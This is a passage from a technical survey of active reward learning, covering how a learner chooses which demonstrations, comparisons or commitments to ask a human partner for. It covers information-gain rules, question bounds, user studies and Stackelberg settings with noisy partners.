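$$\mathrm{PAC\text{-}EIG}(s_0) = I(\tau; E \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\tau \mid E, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0)\right].$$

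To estimate it, the learner:

1. draws a few hundred Q-functions from its posterior;
2. picks the action in each state that is most often optimal across the samples, and works out $E$ for every sample;
3. groups the samples that have identical values of $E$;
4. simulates a trajectory from each sample, and compares its probability under the sample's group with its probability under all the samples.

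The policy in step 2 only helps to choose questions. The learner can follow a more cautious one when it acts.

Step 3 works badly in a large environment. With 64 states and four actions, $E$ has 192 components that can vary, so each of a few hundred samples may end up in its own group. The estimate then measures information about the whole Q-function, not just about the learner's mistakes. The version of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* suggests comparing only the variables for states near the trajectory.

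### When the reward itself is the goal

Sometimes the researcher wants to learn the reward itself, for example to explain why mice move through a maze as they do. Bajgar and colleagues recommend a second rule for this, Reward-EIG, which uses the expected information gain from the previous section to choose starting states instead of environments.

The two rules can call for different questions. In the earlier example with cells A and B, the scores for asking about a single push are:

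| Rule | Cell A (east certainly better) | Cell B (better push unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| Reward-EIG | 0.13 bits | 0.085 bits |
| PAC-EIG | 0 bits | 0.046 bits |

Reward-EIG and policy entropy both select cell A, but only Reward-EIG does so for a good reason. Cell A is the better place to ask if the goal is to learn how much the partner values going east. If the goal is only to act well in this environment, the strength of that preference doesn't matter, though it could in another environment where going east has a drawback.

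### Why PAC-EIG cannot get stuck

Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of questions. They consider single-action questions, and the argument has three steps.

The first step finds a state where the learner may be making a serious mistake. If the policy's regret is at least $\varepsilon$, then in some state another action is better by at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Otherwise the policy would lose less than that at every time step, and its total loss would be less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots) = \varepsilon$. While no policy meets the PAC condition, the learner's policy has regret of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$. Since there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, at least one of them has a probability of $\delta/|\mathcal{S}|$ or more of containing such a mistake.

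The second step shows that asking about this state is informative. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the learner's choice is optimal with probability at least $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, because the learner picks the action most likely to be optimal. In that case, the partner takes it at least as often as any other. But some alternative has a probability of at least $\delta/(|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1))$ of being better by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and then the partner prefers it by a factor of at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$. Because the two possibilities predict different responses, the answer is worth at least

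$$\frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}{4|\mathcal{A}|^2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^3|\mathcal{S}|}$$

nats of information on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The third step is that the learner's uncertainty is finite. Counting every action it might choose and every alternative, there are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ three-valued variables, with a total entropy of at most $\log 3$ nats each. Dividing this by the smallest gain per question gives

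$$\text{expected questions} \;\leq\; \frac{4\log(3)\,|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|^3(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^4}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}.$$

The bound also holds for whole trajectories, because a trajectory reveals at least as much as its first action.

### Trillions of questions or fifty

For 64 states, four actions, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the initial uncertainty is at most 844 nats, and each question is guaranteed to remove only $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of them. The bound is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ questions. A partner who answered one per second would need about 75,000 years. (The journal version has a different formula that gives about a tenth of this, but its definitions switch between two and three categories.)

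In the experiments, the learner needed far fewer answers than the bound. The most favourable setting was a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, only two possible starting positions, $\beta = 4$ and a random reward in each cell. The bound for this grid is about $9 \times 10^{12}$, but after about 50 single-action answers the learner had a policy with no regret and met the PAC condition for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$.

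That result came from a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each possible mistake by how often the learner expects to visit the state. Plain PAC-EIG had higher regret, about the same as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk. The weighting helps because most of the 100 cells hardly matter when the task starts in one of two places. This may also explain why Lopes and colleagues saw no benefit on a grid of the same size with unrelated rewards, since they measured errors in the learner's policy across the whole grid.

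On an eight-by-eight grid where the task could start anywhere and $\beta$ was 2, the advantage was smaller. Both information rules beat policy entropy and action entropy but did only about as well as value-at-risk. Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule also performed about equally well, both at learning the reward and at finding a good policy. Action entropy made little further progress after about 50 questions. Each experiment used 16 random grids.

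The proof accounts for much of the difference between the bound and the experimental results. If $\beta$ is infinite, the formula still gives 930 million questions for the 64-state example, although a perfect partner could reveal an optimal policy in 64 answers, one for each state. The rest of the difference arises because the bound also covers the hardest possible rewards, under which a mistake loses only 0.01 per step and the partner's answers hardly reveal it. In the random grids, most rewards were between −10 and 10, and at $\beta = 4$ a difference of 1 between two actions is enough for the partner to take the better one 98% of the time.

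The bound shows that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck the way action entropy does in the jail. Until the PAC condition is met, some question is always worth asking, and the learner will find one. The bound also shows that the number of questions grows no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. But it isn't useful for planning how many demonstrations to collect, and it is weak evidence for choosing questions carefully. A learner that asks about random states picks the informative one at least once in 64 attempts on average, so the same argument gives it a bound only 64 times larger.

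### Bounds for perfect and noisy partners

Most earlier guarantees for active learning assume a partner who never errs. If the learner also knows the transitions, one answer per state is enough to find a good policy, so the theory concentrates on harder versions of the problem. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study a learner that must explore an unknown environment while it works out the reward. Other work from 2021 and 2023 bounds how many samples a learner needs to recover the whole set of feasible rewards when it can only estimate the transitions.

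Bajgar and colleagues state that all earlier bounds assume a perfect partner, but there is an exception. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow errors and assume that the true reward is on a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates. Their learner looks for questions that divide the remaining candidates well, and it identifies the right one with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

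$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

questions, where $\lambda$ depends on the partner's error rate and on how well the available questions can divide the list. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and four actions, and the partner takes each wrong action 4% of the time while the learner assumes 5%. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is then about 200 questions at best, and doubling the list adds only about 15.

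This number is much smaller than $2.4 \times 10^{12}$, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Each candidate must have a single optimal action in every state, and the candidates must differ from one another gradually enough across the states. The learner must also overestimate the error rate. That rate has a fixed limit in this model, whereas a Boltzmann-rational partner makes more errors as two actions become closer in value. If the list includes a reward for every possible policy, Melo and Lopes expect negligible benefit from choosing questions. The newer bound needs no list and covers any prior over rewards.

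The method requires the learner to know $\beta$ exactly. The PAC condition is defined in terms of the learner's own posterior, so a wrong $\beta$ affects the guarantee as well as the choice of questions. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ becomes overconfident and may stop asking before its policy is good enough.

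## Asking people to compare behaviours they are shown

The methods so far require the partner to act, which is hard when steering a robot arm with many joints. People's own actions also may not show what they want from a machine. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Instead of having the partner act, the learner can show them two trajectories and ask which is better.

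The Boltzmann rule applies to the pair as it would to two actions. Most of this work assumes that a trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \langle \theta, \Phi(\xi) \rangle$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ totals each feature along the trajectory $\xi$. For a car, the features might be its speed, its heading, and its distances from the lane centre and the nearest vehicle. The partner then chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

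$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,\langle \theta,\; \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B) \rangle\right)}.$$

Calculating the likelihood of an answer requires no planning because both trajectories are given. The learner can therefore test thousands of possible weights with little computation, whereas inference from demonstrations usually requires a new plan for each one. The log-likelihood is also concave in $\theta$, so the search for the best weights can't get stuck at a worse local optimum. However, each answer gives at most 1 bit of information.

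### Removing volume

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the learner's belief. An answer $q$ multiplies the belief at each $\theta$ by $P(q \mid \theta)$, so it removes a share $1 - P(q \mid \theta)$. To choose a question, the learner:

1. samples weights from its current belief;
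2. calculates $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$, the average probabilities of the two answers over the samples, for each candidate pair;
3. scores the pair by the expected volume removed, which is $1 - \bar{p}_A^2 - \bar{p}_B^2$;
4. shows the partner the pair with the highest score.

The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely. If the partner is perfect, the answer to such a question usually rules out half the probability in the learner's belief. But an answer can also be unpredictable because the partner has no reason to prefer either trajectory. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories always achieve the maximum score, although the answer reveals nothing. Action entropy had the same flaw when it sent every demonstration to the jail cell. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works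 in practice because the optimiser tends to stop at a local optimum before it finds this useless question.

Sadigh and colleagues also bound the number of questions their method needs to converge. The 2021 paper points out that we can infer little about learning from guarantees about removed volume, because they refer to the belief before the learner rescales it to sum to 1. For example, a question about two identical trajectories removes half the volume at every $\theta$, but rescaling restores the original belief.

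### Informative questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain, the score described earlier for choosing environments. For comparisons, it is

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(q \mid \theta)\right].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, and it is large when the partner finds the trajectories hard to tell apart. The best questions therefore have answers that the learner can't predict but the partner can give confidently.

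In an example from the 2021 paper, a car needs to know how fast its owner wants it to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. To put numbers on this, suppose that a speed loses 1 unit of value for every mph it differs from the owner's favourite, and $\beta = 1$. The scores are:

| Speeds compared (mph) | Volume removed | Information, noisy partner | Information, perfect partner |
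|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 24.9 and 25.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 bits | 1 bit |
| 22 and 28 | 0.5 | 0.76 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between the three questions. In the second, the noisy partner chooses the speed they prefer at most 55% of the time. In the third, someone whose favourite speed is 23 mph chooses 22 over 28 with probability 0.98.

Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights and compared information gain with volume removal, using simulated partners, on four tasks, including driving, tossing an object into baskets and reaching with a robot arm. Information gain led to faster learning of the weights in every task, and the partners gave fewer wrong answers.

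The 2019 user study supported these predictions. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and tossing, and 12 judged a physical Fetch robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in driving and tossing, though not with the robot arm. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants compared the behaviours learned from their answers to each rule's questions, and significantly preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

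Bıyık and colleagues also consider adding an "about equal" button. In simulations, this helped volume removal considerably, partly because identical trajectories no longer get the best score, but the robot still learned faster with information gain. The 2021 paper cites later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into underestimating what the robot has learned.

The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions one at a time by information gain would be nearly as informative as the best possible sequence, but according to the 2021 paper, no such guarantee exists. In both papers, the learner also assigns each question a penalty and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. The proof for this stopping rule compares stopping with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. If the learner can choose questions based on earlier answers, the rule may make it stop too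 early, because one answer can make another question much more useful.

### Starting with a demonstration

A demonstration can give a rough idea of the whole task, and comparisons can then settle the details. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced this combination, and the 2021 paper developed it into a framework called DemPref. After demonstrations $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_L$, the learner's belief is

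$$b_0(\theta) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\exp\left(\beta_D \left\langle \theta,\; \sum_i \Phi(\xi_i) \right\rangle\right),$$

where $\beta_D$ says how far to trust the demonstrations. This is only a rough belief, because it omits the Boltzmann denominator, which also depends on $\theta$. The learner then updates it with the answers to its comparisons.

The partner should give demonstrations before answering comparisons, because the demonstrations will be the same whenever they are given, and the learner can use them to choose better questions. In simulations, the order made only a small difference, but having a demonstration helped a lot. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner did as well as it did with 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce.

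In the 2021 user study of DemPref, 15 people taught a Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods. But the participants rated the combination clearly higher, both for how well the trained robot did the task and as the method they would prefer for future training. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and several robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal because they had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they wouldn't go near it, even when it was on the way.

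This study chose its comparisons by volume removal, so it tested the value of comparisons but not of information gain. Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

The learner can reduce the waiting by choosing several questions at once, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) proposed in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. It can't simply take the highest-scoring questions, because these are often nearly identical, according to the documentation of the *APReL* software library (2021). In a user study from *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), 10 people each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing, in batches of ten. Their driving preferences fell into two groups and their tossing preferences into four. The study was meant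 to show that the method could learn different rewards for different people, so it is not evidence that the method saves questions.

### Choosing what kind of question to ask

DemPref fixes the order of demonstrations and comparisons in advance. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let the learner choose between four kinds of question each time. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction to a trajectory it shows, a comparison, or a yes-or-no judgement of one trajectory. To compare them, the learner treats every answer as accepting a set of trajectories $c^+$ and rejecting another set $c^-$:

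$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\sum_{\xi \in c^+} e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi \in c^+ \cup c^-} e^{\beta R(\xi)}}.$$

When partners give a demonstration, they choose one trajectory over all the others they could have given, while in a comparison they choose it over only one other. The learner finds the most informative question of each kind, scores each by its information gain adjusted for the effort it requires, and asks the one with the highest score.

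Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. However, their formula divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, which shrinks the relative differences in cost between questions. Suppose a demonstration would give 3 bits and a judgement 0.9. The judgement gives more information per unit of cost, at 0.18 bits against 0.15, but their formula scores the demonstration higher, at 1.0 against 0.56.

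In simulations where all questions cost the same, the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons, as in DemPref. When demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. With the costs above, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average across tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than DemPref or learners limited to one kind of question. The advantage was clearest when every question started from the same situation, because repeated demonstrations were then nearly identical.

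All the answers came from a simulated teacher, which always gave the best answer it could find, and the learner assumed the same $\beta$ for every kind of question. A real person may be much less reliable at correcting a robot than at comparing two videos, and that could change which kind of question is best.

### Questions during a drive

Comparisons can also help while the learner is carrying out a task. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, studied a simulated car that could ask its passenger to choose between two immediate actions, such as slowing down and changing lanes. The learner applies the Boltzmann rule to the actions' Q-values and scores each question by how much the answer should improve its next action:

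$$\sum_q P(q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[Q^*(s,a) \mid q\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[Q^*(s,a)\right].$$

(The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum inside the expectation, which would make every score zero.) If the best question's score exceeds a chosen threshold, the car asks it. Otherwise, the car keeps driving.

With simulated passengers, this method drove better than two alternatives while asking fewer questions. One alternative asked when the value of its best action was very uncertain, and the other asked at random times. Myers and colleagues then tested all three on 22 people, who each took five simulated drives with each method:

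| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Participants rated the method significantly better than random questions on all five survey items, but significantly better than the uncertainty rule only on the item about decision points. That rule often produced the same question at consecutive steps, so some of the benefit may come from not repeating questions. The method also assumes that the passenger can answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic in city traffic.

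### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A demonstration can mislead the learner if the partner wasn't paying attention to everything that mattered. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. The learner could conclude that the laptop doesn't matter, and then waste its first few comparisons correcting this belief.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this by changing the belief before the first comparison. An earlier method sorts the features by whether the demonstrations showed them well, showed them poorly or included them although they are irrelevant to the task. The learner fits a Gaussian distribution to its belief after the demonstrations and then edits it:

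- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For poorly demonstrated features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it pulls the weights towards zero. A language model judges relevance from a description of the task.

Information gain then favours questions about the poorly demonstrated features, because the learner is most uncertain about them. The learner can also tell the partner what to focus on, for example by saying it is unsure about the distance to the laptop. It then assumes the partner ignores everything else when answering.

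In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, editing the belief improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, relative to standard information gain. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four comparisons. The explanations helped at first, but when only one feature was poorly demonstrated, the learned behaviour later got worse. If the partner thinks only about the laptop, their answers don't show how much its safety matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

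Twelve people then tried the coffee task under all four combinations of edited or unedited belief and explanation or no explanation. In each condition, they answered 10 questions with the laptop as the neglected feature and 10 with a nearby person as the neglected feature, so each participant answered 80 in total. The edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned behaviour, and using both worked best. In the simulations, explanations without the edited belief had eventually done worse than standard information gain, but with real people they helped after 10 questions. This may be because a simulated partner weighs every feature correctly even without an explanation, which a person watching two videos may find difficult.

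Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and some said they would rather balance the goals themselves.

The study's design favoured the method. The researchers simulated the flawed demonstrations and told the learner which features they had neglected, so it could not misidentify them. They also told participants the four goals of the task and showed them three good trajectories before each condition. The results therefore show how well the learner recovered a reward that participants had been asked to apply, which may be easier than learning what people themselves want.

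## Acting well while still learning

Rules based on information alone rank commitments by how much they help the learner infer the human's reward function. In a shared task, a commitment also earns or loses reward, so the most informative one may be a poor choice.

The earlier example has a perfect partner and two side rooms, worth 1 and 2 points per step. Always opening the better room's door is worth 18 and always opening the other is worth 9, but neither shows the learner which room is better. Opening a random door at every step does, and is worth 16.4.

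If the learner has no idea which room is better, acting well and learning don't conflict. Guessing is worth 13.5 on average, less than opening the random door, which is also more informative. The random door is better because it leaves a choice open to the partner, who knows the goal and can use that choice well. The two aims conflict once the learner is more than about 82% sure. At 90%, opening the favoured door is worth 17.1 on average, 0.7 more than the informative choice. But the informative choice raises the value of every later episode from 17.1 to 18, which makes up for the loss if there is at least one more episode.

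### No commitment is best from every state

These calculations are easy because, with a perfectly rational partner, the best policy for the learner to commit to is always its half of the best joint policy. With a noisy partner, that policy may not be the best one to commit to, and the learner faces a hard planning problem even when it knows the reward and $\beta$ exactly.

Kleine Büning and colleagues call a commitment dominating if, from every state, it is worth at least as much as any other commitment. They prove that a dominating commitment may not exist if the partner's choice probabilities are proportional to any strictly increasing function of the optimal Q-values, as they are in the Boltzmann model.

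Their counterexample is a small maze. At a fork, the partner can go left to a prize worth $x$ or right to a junction. At the junction, only the learner's action matters: it opens either a door to a prize worth $y$ or a door to an empty room. With $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, $\beta = 4$ and no discounting, the values are:

| Door the learner commits to open | Chance that the partner goes left | Value from the fork | Value from the junction |
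|---|---|---|---|
| Door to the small prize | 88% | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Door to the empty room | 98% | 0.98 | 0 |

From the junction, the learner should open the door to the small prize. From the fork, it should commit to the empty room, because the small prize makes the wrong turn more tempting. Committing to the empty room is better overall if fewer than about 8% of episodes start at the junction.

This breaks dynamic programming, the standard way to solve decision processes. Dynamic programming finds the best action in late states first, then treats the values of those states as fixed when it chooses earlier actions. Here it would choose to open the door to the small prize, since 0.5 is more than 0, and keep that choice fixed. But the partner has read the floor plan, so the learner's choice at the junction also changes what the partner does at the fork.

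The learner must also keep its commitment to leave the door to the small prize closed, even after the partner takes the wrong turn. Opening the door at that point would gain 0.5, but a partner who expected the learner to open it would take the wrong turn 12% of the time instead of 2%.

The difficulty disappears at both extremes of $\beta$, because a perfectly rational partner ($\beta \to \infty$) never takes the wrong turn and a partner with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random regardless of the floor plan.

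Kleine Büning and colleagues give another counterexample for an $\varepsilon$-greedy partner, who takes the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so that with two actions the partner errs 10% of the time. The left path is again worth 1, but the right path leads to a room where the correct push earns 2 and the wrong push loses 17. This partner earns only 0.1 on average in the room, but they plan as if they would never err, so they value it at 2 and usually go right. The fork is then worth 0.19. If the learner makes the room worthless, the partner usually goes left and the fork is worth 0.9. A partner who follows a softmax over optimal Q-values also plans as if they would never err.

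### An approximate planner

Kleine Büning and colleagues plan for the Boltzmann partner by acting as if a dominating commitment existed. Their method keeps two value functions. $V$ estimates what the pair will actually earn, and $\hat{V}$ estimates what the partner expects if they make no more mistakes. For each state $s$, the learner:

1. calculates how the partner values every pair of actions, $\hat{Q}(s,a,b) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\hat{V}(s')$;
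2. predicts the partner's response to each of its own actions $a$, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat{Q}(s,a,b))$;
3. picks the action with the highest expected $V$ in the next state, given those responses;
4. updates $V(s)$ using the predicted response and $\hat{V}(s)$ using the partner's best action.

The method repeats this until $V$ stops changing. It accounts for the partner's mistakes in the current state but not for the effect of a later door on an earlier choice. In the fork example, it opens the door to the small prize and earns 0.94 instead of 0.98. It also considers only deterministic commitments, so it would never open a door at random.

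In simulations, this planner consistently outperformed the learner's half of the best joint policy. The advantage was largest for small $\beta$ and almost vanished at $\beta = 20$. A similar method for $\varepsilon$-greedy partners also beat that policy whenever the partner made errors. These tests gave the planner the true reward, so they measured planning, not learning.

### Mazes and random problems

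To test learning and planning together, Kleine Büning and colleagues used Maze-Maker and randomly generated problems with 200 states and four actions for each agent. In the random problems, they drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, with limits on each agent's influence, and the rewards from a Beta distribution. All the partners were simulated. In both environments, the experiments compared a learner that changed its commitment after every episode with a baseline that saw responses to only one random commitment:

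| | Perfect partner | Noisy partner, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner saw in each episode | The partner's whole policy | One trajectory |
| How it estimated the reward | Linear programming | Bayesian sampling, with $\beta$ unknown |
| What the baseline saw | The response to the first commitment | A new trajectory under the first commitment in every episode |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |

With perfect partners, the interactive learner's regret fell well below the baseline's after only a few episodes in both environments. The baseline used Ng and Russell's heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit the response, and more responses to the same commitment would hardly have helped it.

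The comparison with noisy partners is more informative because both learners received the same number of trajectories. The baseline improved with more data, but the interactive learner improved much more. The scoring also didn't favor the interactive learner, since its regret was calculated from the commitments it played, while the baseline's was calculated from the best policy for its current estimate.

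These results support varying the commitment, but they don't show that a learner should sacrifice reward for information. Both interactive learners played the best commitment they could find for their current estimate, and their commitments varied because their estimates changed. The simulated noisy partner also followed the same kind of response model that the learner assumed.

The no-regret guarantee that Kleine Büning and colleagues prove covers only perfect partners.

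### Regret bounds when the rewards differ

*Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) proves regret bounds for noisy partners in a different problem, where the learner and the partner have separate rewards and the learner observes only its own.

In the shared task, the partner's reward is also the learner's goal. With separate rewards, the learner needs the partner's reward only to predict their responses, so it can ignore any part of that reward that doesn't affect the partner's behaviour. But it can no longer assume that giving the partner more freedom helps, because the partner may use that freedom in ways that lower the learner's own reward.

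The partner follows the entropy-regularised model with a known inverse temperature $\eta$. In the simplest case they are short-sighted and care only about the reward for the current step. The learner works as follows:

1. It calculates how well each candidate reward explains the partner's past actions and keeps all those whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. With high probability, this confidence set contains the true reward.
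2. It chooses the commitment that would earn the most under the most favourable reward in the set, allowing in a similar way for its uncertainty about its own future rewards.
3. It plays that commitment for an episode, observes the partner's actions and its own rewards, and updates the set.

Step 2 is called optimistic planning. The commitment is good if the favourable reward is close to the true one. Otherwise, the partner's responses will usually differ from the prediction and the set will shrink, so the learner at least gains information from the loss.

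The proof splits the learner's loss into errors about its own future rewards and errors in predicting the partner. If the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, the total regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most of order

$$H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{T} + (1+\eta B)\,H^2 d\sqrt{T} + e^{4\eta B}(1+\eta B)^3 H^2 d^2 \log T,$$

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. $B$ limits how far the partner's Q-values can be from the value of the state. The first term comes from the learner's uncertainty about its own rewards and the transitions, and the other two come from its uncertainty about the partner. Since the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per episode eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

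The last term grows only logarithmically with $T$, but it can be very large. At $\eta = 4$ and $B = 1$, the factor $e^{4\eta B}(1+\eta B)^3$ is about 1.1 billion. The learner can't lose more than $H$ in an episode, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first billion episodes. The exponential factor arises because a careful partner takes some actions very rarely, as described earlier. Under this model, an action's probability can be as low as $e^{-\eta B}$, and the bound contains the inverse of that probability raised to the fourth power.

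Optimising over the whole confidence set also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues give a faster version that uses only the best-fitting reward and adds a bonus for uncertain commitments, but it has a weaker bound, in which the exponential factor also multiplies one of the $\sqrt{T}$ terms.

### Partners who plan ahead

A far-sighted partner is harder to predict because their choices depend on where they expect to end up. If the learner's model of the transitions is wrong, its model of the partner will be wrong too. Chen and colleagues handle this by estimating the transitions and both rewards together. The learner keeps every model of all three that fits the data well enough, then plays the commitment that is best under the most favourable one.

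Regret again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, plus a term in $\log T$ that can be exponential in $\eta H$. The general bound depends on eluder dimensions instead of the number of features. These measure how often a learner using a given class of models can fit all its past data and still predict the next observation wrongly.

The theorem also requires a known linear constraint on the partner's reward. For example, the learner might know that the partner's reward, averaged over the partner's actions, is 0.5 for every state and every action of the learner. Without such a constraint, one number per state would remain undetermined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint excludes some far-sighted partners. It also excludes every interesting version of Maze-Maker, because the reward there depends only on the state. Averaging over actions changes nothing, so the constraint would force all states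 to have the same reward.

Mao and colleagues also study far-sighted partners with different goals, but their algorithm doesn't use optimism. It alternates between fitting the partner's reward to new trajectories by maximum likelihood and adjusting the joint policy to increase the learner's own reward. They prove that it converges at $O(1/\sqrt{K})$ over $K$ iterations. This rate describes the progress of the optimisation and doesn't bound how much reward the learner loses along the way.

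When the partner's type changes randomly from round to round, a learner who sees only the partner's actions may not be able to act well, even if the partner responds perfectly. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* shows that regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner also finds out the partner's type after each round, though the bound still grows exponentially with the number of the learner's actions.

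The method limits how much reward the learner loses while experimenting by eliminating bad commitments. In each phase, the learner estimates how common the types are and how the more common types respond. It then discards commitments that are clearly worse than the best by more than some tolerance, halves the tolerance and starts again. The learner loses less reward in later experiments because only nearly optimal commitments remain.

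### Putting a price on information

A more direct approach is to give information a price. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, the learner chooses the action $u$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{J}(u \mid \hat{\theta}_t) - \rho_t\,\mathcal{H}(u \mid \hat{\theta}_t).$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the learner's expected cost if its current estimate $\hat{\theta}_t$ of the partner's parameters is correct. $\mathcal{H}$ summarises the Fisher information in the partner's response, using one of the standard criteria from optimal design. The weight $\rho_t$ shrinks to zero over time. In the experiments, it also drops almost to zero whenever the latest response has barely changed the estimate.

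The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true parameters. If both players' costs are quadratic and the learner's expected cost is strictly convex, the learner's actions also converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the best commitment against this noisy partner.

However, the proof assumes that any two different parameter values predict different responses to every action the learner could take. The quadratic game satisfies this assumption because the parameters determine both the average and the spread of the partner's responses. But under this assumption, a learner that never explored would also eventually learn the true parameters, so the theorem doesn't show that the information bonus is necessary. The example with two side rooms violates the assumption.

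The bonus sped up learning in simulations with three unknown parameters. Over 300 runs of 100 rounds, the learner with the bonus was typically closer to the equilibrium in the early rounds than one that only minimised its expected cost. Its parameter estimates varied much less after 20 rounds. By the end, the two learners performed about equally well. In a separate test of pure learning, with 50 runs of 20 rounds, all three optimal-design criteria gave more precise estimates than random actions. The paper does not bound how much performance is lost to learning over a finite number of rounds, and leaves this as an open question.

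### What an expert partner reveals and hides

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) returns to shared rewards. The partner knows the reward and always gives the best response to the learner's action. Unlike the learner in the maze, this learner also receives a noisy observation of the shared reward after each round, so Zhao and colleagues can measure how much the partner's responses add to what the learner could discover by trial and error alone.

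Responses help most when the learner can copy them. Suppose the learner chooses a direction $a$, the partner chooses a direction $b$, and the reward is $\theta \cdot a + \theta \cdot b$, where $\theta$ is a direction hidden from the learner. The partner always chooses $\theta$, which is also the learner's best action, so the learner needs only one clearly observed response. If its observations are noisy, it can average them.

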